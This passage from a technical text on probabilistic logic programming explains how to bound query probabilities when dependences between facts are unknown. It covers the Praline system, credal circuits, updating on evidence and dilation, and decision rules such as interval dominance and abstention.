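In Andrea's program with everything in one choice space, the first group contains rain, the car and the visit to her parents. Its constraints put the probability of a visit between .50 and .60. This interval carries over to the second group, which contains the visit, late work and `h`. There, the probability of no visit and no late work is at least .40 + .80 − 1 = .20 and at most .50, and these bounds are exact.

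The message is a single interval because the groups share only one yes-or-no statement. If they share several, the message has to describe a set of joint distributions over those statements, and sending a separate interval for each one could make the result too wide. Three passes through the tree are enough to bound any query about statements within one group. Each stated probability must also concern statements from a single group. Van der Gaag warns that the intervals may be too wide for practical use. Since they are exact, only more information can narrow them.

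### Praline

Praline, the language of Wang and colleagues, extends Datalog, a simpler relative of Prolog that programmers often use to analyse software. Each uncertain fact belongs to a correlation class. Facts in different classes are independent, while facts in the same class may depend on each other in any way that fits the stated probabilities. A correlation class is therefore a choice space of yes-or-no facts, except that it can also include conditional probabilities. For example, `0.8 :: a | c` means that `a` has probability .8 if `c` is true, and leaves the probability of `a` unspecified if `c` is false. Rules can also be probabilistic, and such rules are independent of each other and of the facts.

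The earlier heart disease program has two rules, written here with `not` for Praline's negation sign:

```
0.85 :: heart_disease :- abnormal_ecg, troponin_high, chest_pain.
0.60 :: heart_disease :- abnormal_ecg, high_bnp, chest_pain,
                         not troponin_high.
```

The patient has chest pain, and an abnormal electrocardiogram and high troponin occur together with probability .018, so the first rule contributes .85 × .018 = .0153. The second rule can apply only when the electrocardiogram is abnormal but troponin is not high, which has probability .012. If high BNP, a hormone the heart releases under strain, has probability .01 and may depend on the other tests, this rule contributes between 0 and .60 × .01 = .006. The total is between 1.5% and 2.1%, the interval that Wang and colleagues report. If all three tests are independent, the total is .07%, their other figure.

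The width of this interval comes entirely from BNP, which appears in no conditional probability. Praline's default is to put two facts in the same class only if a chain of conditional probabilities connects them. BNP would then have its own class, and the answer would be a single number, 1.54%. A user who suspects a dependence but can't quantify it must declare the class, or Praline will treat the facts as independent.

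Stated probabilities can also contradict each other. Suppose `a` has probability .5, `b` has probability .3, and `a` has probability .6 if `b` is true and .7 if `b` is false. The last three numbers imply that `a` has probability .67, so no distribution fits all four, and Praline returns "No solution".

Wang and colleagues also tried to express such programs in ProbLog. They wrote two versions for links A, B and C from the path example, and both match every stated probability. But for the probability that A and C exist and B doesn't, one returns .096 and the other .101. Both answers are near the top of the exact interval, [0, .102], but 0 fits the stated probabilities equally well.

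### How Praline computes its bounds

The exact method gives each class one unknown for every combination of its facts and writes the query's probability as a polynomial in these unknowns. An optimiser then finds the polynomial's minimum and maximum. For the path example, the polynomial simplifies to the earlier formula .54 − .336b, where b is the probability that links A and B both exist, and the interval is [.344, .413]. Without the two conditional probabilities, b could range from .20 to .60 and the interval would be [.338, .473], which contains the independence answer of .419.

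A class of thirteen facts already has 8,192 combinations, so Praline also has a faster method with three steps:

1. Find out whether statements are positively correlated, negatively correlated or independent.
2. Use this to compute rough bounds, working up from the facts to the query.
3. Tighten the rough bounds until each is within a chosen distance δ of the exact one.

First, a solver checks pairs of facts from the same class. Links A and B are positively correlated because b is at least .378, more than the .36 that independence would give. To find correlations between derived statements, Praline traces which facts each statement depends on and whether a negation reverses the effect. The two routes in the example share their first link, and their second links are positively correlated, so the routes are also positively correlated.

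The second step uses a different formula for each kind of correlation. The route through A exists with probability .6 × .6 × .7 = .252, and the route through B with probability .6 × .6 × .8 = .288. The table shows the resulting bounds.

| Correlation between the routes | Both exist | At least one exists |
|---|---|---|
| unknown | [0, .252] | [.288, .540] |
| positive | [.073, .252] | [.288, .467] |
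| negative | [0, .073] | [.467, .540] |
| independent | .073 | .467 |

The first row contains the Fréchet bounds. Knowing that the correlation is positive lowers the upper bound for a path from .540 to .467. This is still well above the exact value of .413, because the formula does not depend on how strongly the routes are correlated.

Anyone reimplementing this step should treat a pair with an unknown correlation as possibly negatively correlated. Taken literally, the printed rules count two statements as positively correlated if some of their facts are positively correlated and none are known to be negatively correlated. If we remove the conditional probabilities but keep A and B in one class, the routes still share their first link, so they would count as positively correlated and the rules would give an upper bound of .467. But the exact upper bound is now .473, so the result would no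 longer be an outer bound.

The third step starts from [.288, .467]. A solver checks whether any permitted distribution gives a path a probability between .288 and .338. None does, so the lower bound rises to .338. The next slice, from .338 to .388, contains possible values, so the exact lower bound must be in it. If the slice is wider than δ, Praline keeps halving it. The upper bound falls to .417 in the same way. Wang and colleagues report these bounds for δ = .05, and they already exclude the independence answer of .419.

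Praline starts outside the interval and works inwards, so its bounds remain valid if it stops early, and it doesn't need a starting value from inside the interval as the bisection method for PSAT does. Most of its solver calls show that a slice contains no possible value. To save time, Praline first tries a simplified version of the problem, with unknowns for derived statements near the query instead of for the original facts. The simplified constraints are looser, so if they rule out a slice, the exact ones do too.

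Praline also needs every derivation of the query. Datalog systems normally stop after finding one, so Wang and colleagues modified theirs to keep them all. In a program without negation, missing a derivation can only lower the computed bounds. The lower bound remains valid, but the upper bound may fall below the true probability. Some programs with function symbols have infinitely many ground rules, so they can't all be listed. *Structure-Preserving Uncertainty Propagation in First-Order Proof Search* (Tammet, 2026) describes GK, a theorem prover that searches such programs within set limits and reports when it detects that the search was incomplete. GK doesn't compute bounds for unknown dependence, but a system that did would need a similar warning.

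### How accurate and fast Praline is

Wang and colleagues tested Praline on 30 programs, with δ set to .01. Nineteen analyse encryption software to find places where a device's power consumption could reveal secret data. The other eleven are Bayesian networks to which Wang and colleagues added partly known dependences. The largest program has about 200,000 nodes in its graph of derivations, and one program has 731 facts in a single class.

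The exact method finished on 12 of the 30 programs within three hours each. These 12 programs contain 3,179 queried facts. On them, the faster method's lower bounds were .0017 too low on average, and its upper bounds were .0018 too high. The largest error was .0094, which is below δ.

The faster method finished on all 30 programs. It took under 10 seconds on 60% of them, under 100 seconds on 76%, and about 24 minutes on the largest. To save time in very large classes, it skips the check for correlations between facts and uses only the simplified constraints in the third step. The bounds are still valid, but they lose the δ guarantee and may be further than .01 from the exact ones. Praline could guarantee bounds within .01 for all 663 queried facts in the Bayesian networks and for 73% of the 96,393 in the encryption programs. It is unknown how loose the other bounds are, because the exact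 method is too slow to check them.

Without the third step, the intervals were 17 to 28 times as wide on average, although a few queries with very narrow refined intervals can dominate such an average. Leaving out only the first step hardly changed the running time but made the intervals at least twice as wide. In large classes, the simplified constraints are much weaker without information about correlations.

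These tests show that Praline computes bounds accurately from the probabilities it receives, but not that those probabilities are right. For the encryption programs, the probabilities come partly from counts in other code, and the tests didn't compare the resulting intervals with how often real devices leak data.

### Whether Praline was the first

Wang and colleagues call Praline the first probabilistic Datalog framework in which users can specify arbitrary dependences between input facts. This may be true of Datalog, but they also say they know of no existing technique that can handle problems like the path example. Several earlier ones come close. The linear program of van der Gaag accepts conditional probabilities and can find the range of b, after which one line of arithmetic gives the interval. PrASP accepts conditional probabilities and declared independences, and can return intervals.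 Lukasiewicz's programs from 1998 and logical credal networks also accept conditional probabilities. Wang and colleagues cite none of this work, nor do they cite credal choice logic, which already had groups of dependent facts but accepts only marginals.

Praline's main contribution is that it scales to large programs. Finger and De Bona's PSAT solver handled problems with at most a few hundred variables. Those problems were random formulas chosen to be difficult, though, whereas Praline's programs have structure it can exploit.

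### Circuits

Solvers for programs with independent facts often turn the program into a circuit, a network of additions and multiplications that computes the query's probability. The circuit adds the probabilities of mutually exclusive cases and multiplies the probabilities of parts that share no facts. Building the circuit can be slow, but computing a probability then takes only one pass through it, even if there are billions of worlds.

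Circuits can also compute bounds. In *Imprecise Probabilistic Horn Clause Logic*, Michels, Hommersom and colleagues give rules probability intervals and use this kind of computation to bound queries. In their example, chemicals on board make a ship an environmental hazard with probability between .4 and .6, and other causes do so with probability between .05 and .15. The causes are independent, so the probability that a ship carrying chemicals is a hazard is between 1 − .6 × .95 = .43 and 1 − .4 × .85 = .66.

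Because these rules contain no negation, making a rule more probable never makes a query less probable. Two ordinary computations therefore give the bounds, one using the lowest value of every interval and one using the highest. Michels and colleagues proved that computing bounds in their language is no harder than computing a single probability. But their method assumes that rules are independent, so it does not handle unknown dependence.

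A credal circuit can bound queries in large programs. The weights in an addition may come from any distribution in a credal set, and each addition uses the weights that make its result as low or as high as possible. The bounds are exact if each imprecise choice space appears in only one addition. If a choice space appears in several, those additions may use different distributions for it, so the result is only an outer bound.

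Suppose that, in the earlier example of two independent pairs of switches, the first pair matches with probability .5 and the second with unknown probability t. The query is whether the pairs agree, meaning that both match or neither does. Its probability is .5t + .5(1 − t), which is .5 for any t. A circuit that splits on the first pair first uses the second pair's distribution twice, once in each branch. Minimizing each branch separately sets t to 0 where the first pair matches and to 1 where it doesn't, which gives 0. Maximizing reverses these values and gives 1, so the interval is [0, 1]. A circuit that splits on the second pair first uses that pair's distribution only once and gives exactly .5.

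### Solvers for programs with open rules

For answer set programs under the credal semantics, the hard part is finding out whether the query is true in all, some or none of each world's answer sets. *PASOCS* (Tuckey, Russo and Broda, 2021) presents a solver that can do this for every world in turn. This took 0.7 seconds for a network with 10 uncertain links, over 8 minutes with 20 links, and almost two and a half hours with 24. PASTA, another solver for this semantics, also relies on enumeration.

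PASOCS can also sample worlds at random. It estimates the lower probability as the share of sampled worlds in which the query is true in every answer set, and the upper probability as the share in which it is true in at least one. Tuckey and colleagues tested this on a network with 20 uncertain links in which an unknown agent could remove some nodes. After 100,000 samples, which took about a minute, the estimated interval for a path was [.828, .946]. Two other systems, which return a single probability, gave .889 and .898.

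Sampling error can put either end of a sampled interval inside the exact interval, so the sampled interval is not an outer bound. The reported standard errors are .0024 for the lower end and .0015 for the upper. Moving each end outwards by two standard errors gives [.823, .949], which probably contains the exact interval. Sampling also requires a known joint distribution over the facts, so if the dependence between them is unspecified, there is no single distribution to sample from.

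Azzolini and colleagues instead use algebraic model counting on a circuit with two layers. For each world, or combination of uncertain facts, the inner layer counts the answer sets and how many of them contain the query. It passes on the pair (1, 1) if all of them contain it, (0, 1) if only some do, and (0, 0) if none do. The outer layer multiplies each pair by the probability of its world and adds up the results. In the train example, the world with only snow contributes (0, .24), the world with only a signal failure (.14, .14), and the world with both (.06, .06). The sum is (.20, .44), so one pass gives both the lower and upper bounds.

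The table shows the largest problems each method solved within an hour. All the programs contain weak constraints, and the first four rows concern assigning papers to reviewers.

| Problem | One world at a time | Two-layer circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 papers | 18 reviewers | 11 reviewers |
| 4 papers | 8 reviewers | 9 reviewers |
| 6 papers | 5 reviewers | 8 reviewers |
| 10 papers | none | 7 reviewers |
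| viral marketing | 4 people | 10 people |

With few papers, going through the worlds one at a time works better than using the circuit, partly because it only has to find the best answer sets, while the circuit considers all of them. The circuit does better as the number of answer sets grows, until it apparently runs out of memory. These programs are much smaller than Praline's because open rules and weak constraints add a hard search problem in every world.

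### Recognising a loose bound

A wide interval may come from a loose bound or from real ignorance about the dependence. Bounding the query and its negation separately is one way to tell. The exact lower probability of a query and upper probability of its negation always add up to 1. The world-by-world method gives at least .40 for "Andrea visits her parents" and at most .50 for "she doesn't". These add up to .90, so at least one is loose. The test doesn't work for methods that calculate the bounds for a negation directly from those for the query, as the second step of Praline does, because the sum is then always 1.

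A more reliable test is to look for permitted distributions that make the query's probability as low or as high as possible. The exact interval must include every probability we find this way. If we find distributions in which the probability of a visit is .50 and .60, an outer bound of [.40, .70] is too wide by at most .10 at each end. If the probabilities we find equal the ends of the outer bound, the bound is exact.

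A loose outer bound is safe for making decisions, though it can cause needless abstention. Suppose Andrea's parents will cook if the probability of a visit is above .45. With the exact interval, [.50, .60], they would cook, but with an outer bound of [.40, .70], they would abstain. An outer bound can't make them decide when they should abstain, because if it lies wholly on one side of the threshold, so does the exact interval inside it. Sampled bounds and column generation stopped early lack this guarantee because both can give an interval that is too narrow.

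In a large program, it therefore makes sense to compute rough bounds for every query first and refine only the undecided ones. Where Praline's guarantee holds with δ = .01, a query that the exact interval would decide can remain undecided after refinement only if that interval has an endpoint within .01 of the threshold.

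## Updating the bounds on evidence

A user often knows something already when asking a query, for instance that Andrea has taken her car. Antonucci and Facchini define bounds only for queries without evidence, but the definition extends easily. Each distribution P in the credal set gives the query Q a conditional probability given the evidence E,

P(Q | E) = P(Q and E) / P(E).

The smallest of these values is the lower conditional probability, and the largest is the upper. In *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, Gong and Meng (2017) call this method of updating the generalized Bayes rule and compare it with two others.

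In the Andrea program with rain and the car in one choice space, the probability t that both are true is between 0 and .10. A neighbour tells us only that rain and the car agree, meaning that both are true or both are false. This evidence has probability .4 + 2t, so the probability of rain given the evidence is t / (.4 + 2t). This ratio rises with t, from 0 to .10/.60 = .167. The evidence therefore changes the probability of rain from exactly .10 to the interval [0, .167].

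### From a ratio to a linear program

With more unknowns, we need a solver. The numerator and denominator of the ratio are linear in the probabilities of the worlds, but the ratio is not. Finding its minimum and maximum is a linear-fractional program, and in 1962 Charnes and Cooper showed how to make such a program linear. Their method multiplies the probability of every world by s = 1/P(E). The rescaled values for the worlds where the evidence is true then add to 1, so they are conditional probabilities. The marginals are multiplied by s too, and s becomes one more unknown.

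Late work doesn't matter here, so four worlds are enough. Writing z for the rescaled probabilities, with the same subscripts as before, we get this program for the upper probability of rain:

```
maximise     z_rc
subject to   z_rc + z_r = .1 s              (rain)
             z_rc + z_c = .5 s              (car)
             z_rc + z_r + z_c + z_0 = s     (all worlds)
             z_rc + z_0 = 1                 (evidence)
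             no unknown is negative
```

The solution has z_rc = .167 and s = 1.667. Dividing z_rc by s gives t = .10, which specifies the distribution that attains the bound.

The dual again supplies a proof. In each of the four worlds,

5 [rain and car] − [neither] ≤ 5 [rain] + [car] − 1.

The right side averages 5 × .1 + .5 − 1 = 0, so "neither" is at least five times as probable as "rain and car". It therefore rains in at most one sixth of the cases where the two agree.

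If we only need to know whether P(Q | E) exceeds a threshold c, we can skip the rescaling and minimise P(Q and E) − c × P(E), which is already linear. If the minimum is positive, P(Q | E) exceeds c under every distribution.

The method also works with several choice spaces if only one is imprecise. Suppose late work has its own choice space and we learn that Andrea did not meet her friends. She never meets them when she works late, so the probability that she worked late becomes .2 / (.68 − .8t), which lies between .29 and .33. It was exactly .20 before the evidence, but the probability of the evidence also depends on rain and the car, and the dependence between those two is unknown.

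With more than one imprecise space, the extremes still occur at extreme points of the separate credal sets, but there may be too many combinations to try. In an example from da Rocha and colleagues, two variables influence a third. If each variable has four values and each credal set has four extreme points, there are 4^18 combinations, or about 69 billion.

### Evidence that may have probability zero

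The ratio has no value under a distribution that gives the evidence probability 0. Suppose it rains and Andrea has the car, and we ask whether she will work late. If late work has its own choice space, the answer is .2 for every positive t, but at t = 0 it is 0/0. Some definitions avoid the problem by requiring the evidence to have a positive lower probability, which would leave this query without an answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) instead drops the distributions under which the evidence is impossible. That gives .2, which makes sense because the evidence has occurred.

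The rescaled linear program automatically excludes distributions with P(E) = 0, because its last equation has no solution for them. If the linear program has no solution, the evidence contradicts the stated probabilities or the rules, and the user should look for the mistake.

### A formula for open rules

Answer set programs under the credal semantics don't need an optimiser for this. Cozman and Mauá give a closed form for the two bounds:

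lower P(Q | E) = lower P(Q and E) / (lower P(Q and E) + upper P(not Q and E))

upper P(Q | E) = upper P(Q and E) / (upper P(Q and E) + lower P(not Q and E))

In the train example, suppose the train is late and we want the probability of a signal failure. A failure always makes the train late, so "failure and late" has probability exactly .20. "No failure and late" requires snow to cause the delay, and its probability is between 0 and .24. The lower bound is .20 / (.20 + .24) ≈ .45 and the upper bound is .20 / .20 = 1.

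The formula is exact here because we can assign each world's probability to any of its answer sets, independently of the other worlds. To minimize the probability of Q given E, we choose an answer set with E but not Q in every world that has one. In the remaining worlds, we choose an answer set without E if there is one. These choices never conflict, so a single distribution both minimizes the probability of "Q and E" and maximizes the probability of "not Q and E".

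The formula can give 0/0. For example, the program derives `nq` ("on time") only when it snows, and even then it may not, so the lower bound for snow given `nq` is 0 / (0 + 0). Cozman and Mauá set this bound to 1, which agrees with dropping the distributions that give the evidence probability zero. The dPASP system of Geh and colleagues uses the same formula and special cases.

### Where the formula fails

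For credal sets defined by marginals, the two terms may reach their extremes at different distributions, as they do when the neighbour reports that rain and the car agree.

| | t = 0 | t = .10 |
|---|---|---|
| rain and car | 0 | .10 |
| neither | .40 | .50 |
| **rain, given that they agree** | **0** | **.167** |

The formula for the upper bound combines the highest probability of "rain and car", .10, with the lowest probability of "neither", .40, which gives .10 / (.10 + .40) = .20. But the highest probability requires t = .10 and the lowest requires t = 0, so no permitted distribution gives .20.

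The error can be much larger. Suppose two switches are each on with probability .5, and we learn that they match. "Both on" and "both off" always have the same probability, because each switch is equally likely to be on or off. The first switch is therefore on with probability exactly .5, but the formula gives [0, 1].

The formula's interval is never too narrow, though. The ratio rises with the probability of "Q and E" and falls with that of "not Q and E", so putting each at its own extreme gives an outer bound. The bound is exact whenever one distribution attains both extremes, as happens for rain given a visit to Andrea's parents. She always visits when it rains, so "rain and visit" has probability .10 under every distribution. "No rain and visit" has probability .50 − t, between .40 and .50. The formula gives .10/.60 = .167 and .10/.50 = .20, and both are correct.

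It is also exact whenever the evidence has an exact probability, because "not Q and E" is then least probable precisely when "Q and E" is most probable. This covers evidence about a single fact with a stated marginal. For more complicated evidence in a program with open dependence, the linear program is safer.

### When any evidence widens the interval

We toss two fair coins whose outcomes may depend on each other in any way. The first lands heads with probability exactly .5. Let t be the probability that both land heads, which can be anything from 0 to .5. If we see the second coin land heads, the first is heads with probability t/.5 = 2t, so its interval is [0, 1]. If the second lands tails, the probability is 1 − 2t, and the interval is again [0, 1].

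This is dilation, which Gong and Meng define strictly: every possible outcome of an observation must give an interval that extends beyond the original one at both ends. *Symbolic Parameter Learning in Probabilistic Answer Set Programming* (Azzolini, Gentili and Riguzzi, 2024) describes a small network in which the probability of a path lies in [0, .06]. Observing that a certain link exists widens the interval to [0, .20]. This example does not meet the strict definition, because no path is possible without the link, and observing its absence would narrow the interval to [0, 0].

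Andrea's program does dilate. Rain has probability .10, and once we know whether she has the car, the interval is [0, .20] either way.

### Is dilation a fault?

The philosopher Roger White argued in 2010 that it is. In his example, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you know nothing about some proposition X. Someone takes a fair coin, writes whichever of "X" and "not X" is true on the heads side and the other on the tails side, and hides which side is which. The coin lands with "X" facing up. Under the generalized Bayes rule, your probability for heads goes from .5 to [0, 1], even though seeing "X" seems to tell you almost nothing about whether the coin landed heads.

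The usual reply is that seeing "X" is evidence about how the coin landed, but you don't know whether it favors heads or tails. If X is probably true, it is good evidence of heads, and if X is probably false, it is good evidence of tails. It is irrelevant only if X has probability .5, and nothing in the story implies that. Hart and Titelbaum suggested in 2015 that such cases feel odd because the evidence is an "if and only if" statement, which people find hard to reason about even with exact probabilities. That may explain White's coin, but it doesn't explain the two coins above, where the evidence is simply "heads".

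White also appeals to the reflection principle, which requires your present probabilities to match the ones you expect to have later. On this argument, if you know that you will end up at [0, 1] whatever you see, you should start there. Joyce, Topey, and Bradley and Steele answer that a belief is the whole set of distributions, and the sets after the two outcomes differ even if their intervals are the same. In the two-coin example, a distribution that gives the first coin probability 2t after heads gives it 1 − 2t after tails. These average .5, so no distribution gives it probability 1 in both cases.

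A more practical objection comes from I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision for someone with a single distribution. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) point out in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* that dilation breaks this rule. Suppose a ticket costs .40 and pays 1 if the first coin lands heads. Before a person sees the second coin, buying the ticket has an expected gain of .10 under every distribution. Afterwards the expected gain could be as low as −.40, so someone who judges by the worst case declines. That person would do better to pay .05 not to see the second coin.

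*Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) takes dilation as a reason to study other updating rules. But the alternatives that Gong and Meng examine have worse problems. In their example, one of three prisoners, A, B and C, is chosen at random to go free. A asks the guard to name one of the other two who will not, and the guard names B. We don't know how the guard chooses between B and C when A is the lucky one, so the generalized Bayes rule gives A a chance between 0 and 1/2. Dempster's rule, which divides the upper probability of "Q and E" by the upper probability of E, gives exactly 1/2. The geometric rule does the same with lower probabilities and gives 0. By symmetry, both rules give the same answers if the guard names C. So before the guard speaks, A's chance is already certain to rise from 1/3 under Dempster's rule and to fall under the geometric rule, and anyone who bets on such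 numbers can be made to lose for sure. Neither rule would help with the two coins, because the second coin's probability is exact, so its upper and lower probabilities are equal and all three rules give [0, 1].

In *Trust the Evidence*, Molinari (2023) accepts that Good's theorem fails for sets of distributions, but argues that a rational person can still value evidence in the sense of deferring to a better-informed self. This argument defends the person's beliefs, but the person with the ticket still loses by looking at the evidence.

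One remedy is to ignore the evidence when making the decision. In *When Ignorance is Bliss*, Grünwald and Halpern (2014) consider a doctor who learns a patient's address before choosing whether to treat flu or tuberculosis. The address may be related to the disease, but the doctor doesn't know how. They prove that if only the probability of the disease is known, ignoring the address gives the best worst-case result. If one disease has probability 1/3, a doctor who ignores the address and always bets on the other disease is wrong a third of the time. Updating on the address widens the probability to the interval [0, 1]. The best worst-case choice is then to toss a coin, which is wrong half the time.

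The result carries over to programs with exact marginals for both the query and the evidence. Ignoring the evidence gives the same expected loss under every distribution in the credal set. Under one of these distributions, the query and the evidence are independent, so using the evidence cannot reduce the expected loss, and no other policy can have a lower worst-case expected loss.

This guarantee has two limits. First, it holds only on average over all outcomes of the evidence. Someone who ignores the car and puts rain at .10 every day is right on average, but if it rains only on days when Andrea has the car, the probability on those days is .20. The average doesn't protect someone who asks only on such days. Second, the guarantee fails when the credal set excludes independence. If we know that both coins land heads together at least 35% of the time, then guessing that the first matches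 the second is right at least 70% of the time, and ignoring the second coin would lose that accuracy.

### Keeping a query decided

Suppose an outdoor event will go ahead if the probability of rain is below .15. With rain at .10, the query is decided. If the organisers then look up whether Andrea has her car and condition on the answer, the bounds on rain become [0, .20] and the query is undecided, whichever answer they find. Evidence about a fact in the same choice space as rain can always have this effect, but evidence about late work alone cannot if late work has its own choice space.

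The table shows how further knowledge about rain and the car changes the result.

| What we know about rain and the car | Rain, if she has the car | Rain, if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| only the marginals | [0, .20] | [0, .20] |
| rain doesn't make her less likely to take it | [.10, .20] | [0, .10] |
| she takes it on 95% of rainy days and 45% of dry days | .19 | .01 |
| they are independent | .10 | .10 |

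Knowing just the direction of the dependence is enough to decide the query on days without the car. The two conditional probabilities decide it on all days, and they make the evidence useful, since the event now goes ahead only on days without the car. Independence also keeps the query decided, but it makes looking at the car pointless. So before adding evidence to a query, it helps to check whether the program constrains how the two are related. If it doesn't, a conditional probability for that pair of facts is probably the most useful thing to collect.

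When an interval starts at [0, 1], some knowledge of the dependence is also necessary before uncertain evidence can narrow it. Two switches with marginals of .5 can match with any probability from 0 to 1. Suppose a sensor, independent of the switches, is right 90% of the time and reports a match. The interval stays at [0, 1], because a distribution that gives a match probability 0 or 1 still does so after the report. Philosophers call this belief inertia, and more reports from similar sensors would not change it. But if old records limit the probability of a match to between .10 and .90, the same report moves the interval to [.50, .99].

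## Deciding or abstaining on the strength of an interval

Suppose Andrea's friends want to know whether to expect her tonight. A program that returns one probability would answer "yes" if `h` is more probable than not, and "no" otherwise. Antonucci and Facchini apply the same threshold to intervals. The answer is "yes" if the whole interval is above .5 and "no" if it is all below .5. If the interval contains .5, the system abstains.

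Some intervals only touch the threshold, such as [.20, .50] for Andrea with everything in one choice space and [.50, .70] for the two urns. We count these as undecided because solvers often return bounds that are slightly too wide. A solver may return an upper bound of .5004 when the exact value is .50, so if touching intervals counted as decided, the answer could depend on rounding. There is still a case for deciding them, since "no" is at least as good an answer as "yes" under every distribution in Andrea's credal set.

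### What the rule guarantees

If the marginals and the declared independences are right, the credal set contains the true joint distribution, so the true probability of the query lies in the interval. If the lower probability is above .5, the true probability is too, and someone who knew the whole joint distribution would also answer "yes". The same argument works for "no" when the upper probability is below .5, and for outer bounds, since they contain the interval.

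If a program's alternatives share no atoms, the independence answer lies in the interval, so whenever the interval rule decides a query, its decision is consistent with that answer.

The guarantee is that the chosen answer is the better one, though it can still be wrong on a particular day. With the interval [.32, .40], "no" is the better answer, but Andrea still meets her friends on 32% to 40% of working days. An interval of [.51, .52] is also decided, but acting on it is hardly better than tossing a coin.

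The guarantee also depends on the marginals being correct. If Andrea really has the car on 20% of days instead of 50%, the interval [.32, .40] should have been [.56, .64], and the right answer is "yes". The upper bound is .8 times the probability of no car, so if the other two figures are right, it stays below .5 and "no" remains the right answer as long as she has the car on more than 37.5% of days.

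### Criteria for choosing with a set of distributions

With a single distribution, the usual advice is to choose the option with the highest expected reward. With a credal set, each option has a range of expected rewards, and there are several ways to compare them. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, sets out the main ones:

- Interval dominance rejects an option if its highest expected reward is below the lowest expected reward of some other option.
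- Maximality rejects an option if some other option has a higher expected reward under every distribution.
- E-admissibility rejects an option unless it is the best one under at least one distribution.
- Γ-maximin chooses the option whose lowest expected reward is highest. We will call this the worst-case rule.

For a yes-or-no query with equal error costs, the first three agree. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and let p be the probability of the query. "Yes" then has expected reward p and "no" has 1 − p. Maximality rejects "no" if p > 1 − p for every p in the interval, which means the lower probability is above .5. E-admissibility rejects "no" under the same condition, because "no" is then never the best answer. Interval dominance rejects "no" if the lowest expected reward of "yes" exceeds the highest expected reward of "no". Both occur at the lower probability, so the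 condition is the same.

Unequal costs only move the threshold. If a wrong "yes" costs a and a wrong "no" costs b, then "yes" has expected cost (1 − p)a and "no" has pb. "Yes" is better if

p > a / (a + b).

Suppose the friends are cooking, and having no food for Andrea is three times as bad as wasting a portion. The threshold is then 1/4, so the interval [.32, .40] now gives "yes", while [.20, .50] is still undecided.

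The criteria can disagree when there are more than two options. In an example from Troffaes, a coin lands heads with a probability between .28 and .70, and a person may take one of six bets.

| Bet | Heads | Tails | Expected reward | Interval dominance | Maximality | E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | [1.12, 2.80] | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | [1.20, 2.88] | keeps | keeps | keeps |
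| 3 | 3 | 2 | [2.28, 2.70] | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| 4 | .5 | 3 | [1.25, 2.30] | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | keeps | keeps | rejects |
| 6 | 4.1 | −.3 | [.93, 2.78] | keeps | rejects | rejects |

Bet 6 is worse than bet 1 under every permitted distribution, but interval dominance keeps it because their ranges of expected payoff overlap. Bet 5 is never the best choice, since bet 2 beats it if the probability of heads is below .41 and bet 3 beats it if that probability is above .35. Maximality still keeps bet 5 because no single bet beats it for every permitted probability. The worst-case rule even chooses it, because its certain payoff of 2.35 is more than any other bet guarantees.

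Interval dominance requires the least computation. For n options, it requires solving 2n linear programs, whereas maximality requires n² − n. Troffaes suggests using it as a first filter, since it never rejects an option that maximality or E-admissibility would keep.

### What an abstention is worth

Abstaining, like bet 5, gives the same reward whatever happens. Let v be the value of that reward, where a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Answering "yes" guarantees an expected reward of at least the lower probability, and answering "no" guarantees at least 1 minus the upper probability. Someone who follows the worst-case rule therefore abstains if v is greater than both of these minimums.

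The table applies this to Andrea's friends with v = .55.

| Grouping | Interval for `h` | "Yes" guarantees | "No" guarantees | Abstaining | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all three open | [.20, .50] | .20 | .50 | .55 | abstain |
| rain and car open | [.32, .40] | .32 | .60 | .55 | "no" |
| all independent | .36 | .36 | .64 | .55 | "no" |

Declaring late work independent is enough to turn an abstention into an answer. If v were .62, the friends would abstain in the second row too, and would answer only under the full independence assumption.

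Antonucci and Facchini's rule corresponds to v = .5, apart from ties. Their system gives an answer when one of the two options is guaranteed to have more than an even chance of being right.

In the first row, the other criteria rule out "yes" but leave both "no" and abstaining as options. "No" is better if the probability of `h` is below .45, and abstaining is better if it is above. To choose abstaining, one must also commit to judging options by their worst case.

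Whether abstaining makes sense when v is below .5 is disputed. In *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, Isaac Levi (1999) compares two games in which a player who knows nothing about the probabilities of two hypotheses can bet on one of them or decline. In the first game, a right guess wins $55 and a wrong one loses $45, so declining is worth v = .45. In the second, a right guess wins $45 and a wrong one loses $55, so v = .55. Levi holds that declining is reasonable only in the second game, where it is the best choice if the probability is between .45 and .55. In the first game, whatever the probability, one of the guesses has a higher expected payoff than declining.

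Maximality allows declining in both games because neither guess is better than declining under every distribution. Levi objects that this ignores an important difference between the two games. The statistician Peter Walley, who defends maximality, observed that the two criteria agree if the player may also choose at random. A coin toss between the guesses is right half the time under any distribution, which is better than an abstention worth .45. Levi replies that such random choices are rarely available. But a computer can always draw a random number, so a system that is allowed to guess has no reason to abstain when v is below .5.

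### Chow's rule for a single probability

Engineers who build classifiers have long used a similar rule for single probabilities, usually credited to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on rejecting doubtful cases. The classifier picks the more probable answer if its probability is at least v, and otherwise abstains. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues point out that the worst-case rule, maximality and E-admissibility all reduce to maximising expected utility when the credal set has only one member. For a yes-or-no query with an option to abstain, maximising expected utility gives Chow's rule.

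The next table compares the two rules at v = .55. Chow's rule uses the independence answer, and the worst-case rule uses the interval.

| Query | Independence answer | Interval | Chow's rule | Worst-case rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all ten facts true, each .99 | .904 | [.90, .99] | "yes" | "yes" |
| all ten facts true, each .90 | .349 | [0, .90] | "no" | abstain |
| at least one of ten true, each .10 | .651 | [.10, 1] | "yes" | abstain |
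| exactly one of two switches on, each .5 | .5 | [0, 1] | abstain | abstain |
| a fair coin lands heads | .5 | .5 | abstain | abstain |

If the independence answer lies in the interval, the worst-case rule abstains whenever Chow's rule does, and possibly on more queries. Raising v would make Chow's rule abstain more often, but the rule only considers how close the answer is to an even chance and cannot account for unknown dependence. At v = .70, it abstains on the second and third rows, but also on a biased coin known to land heads 65% of the time.

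### Choosing between actions

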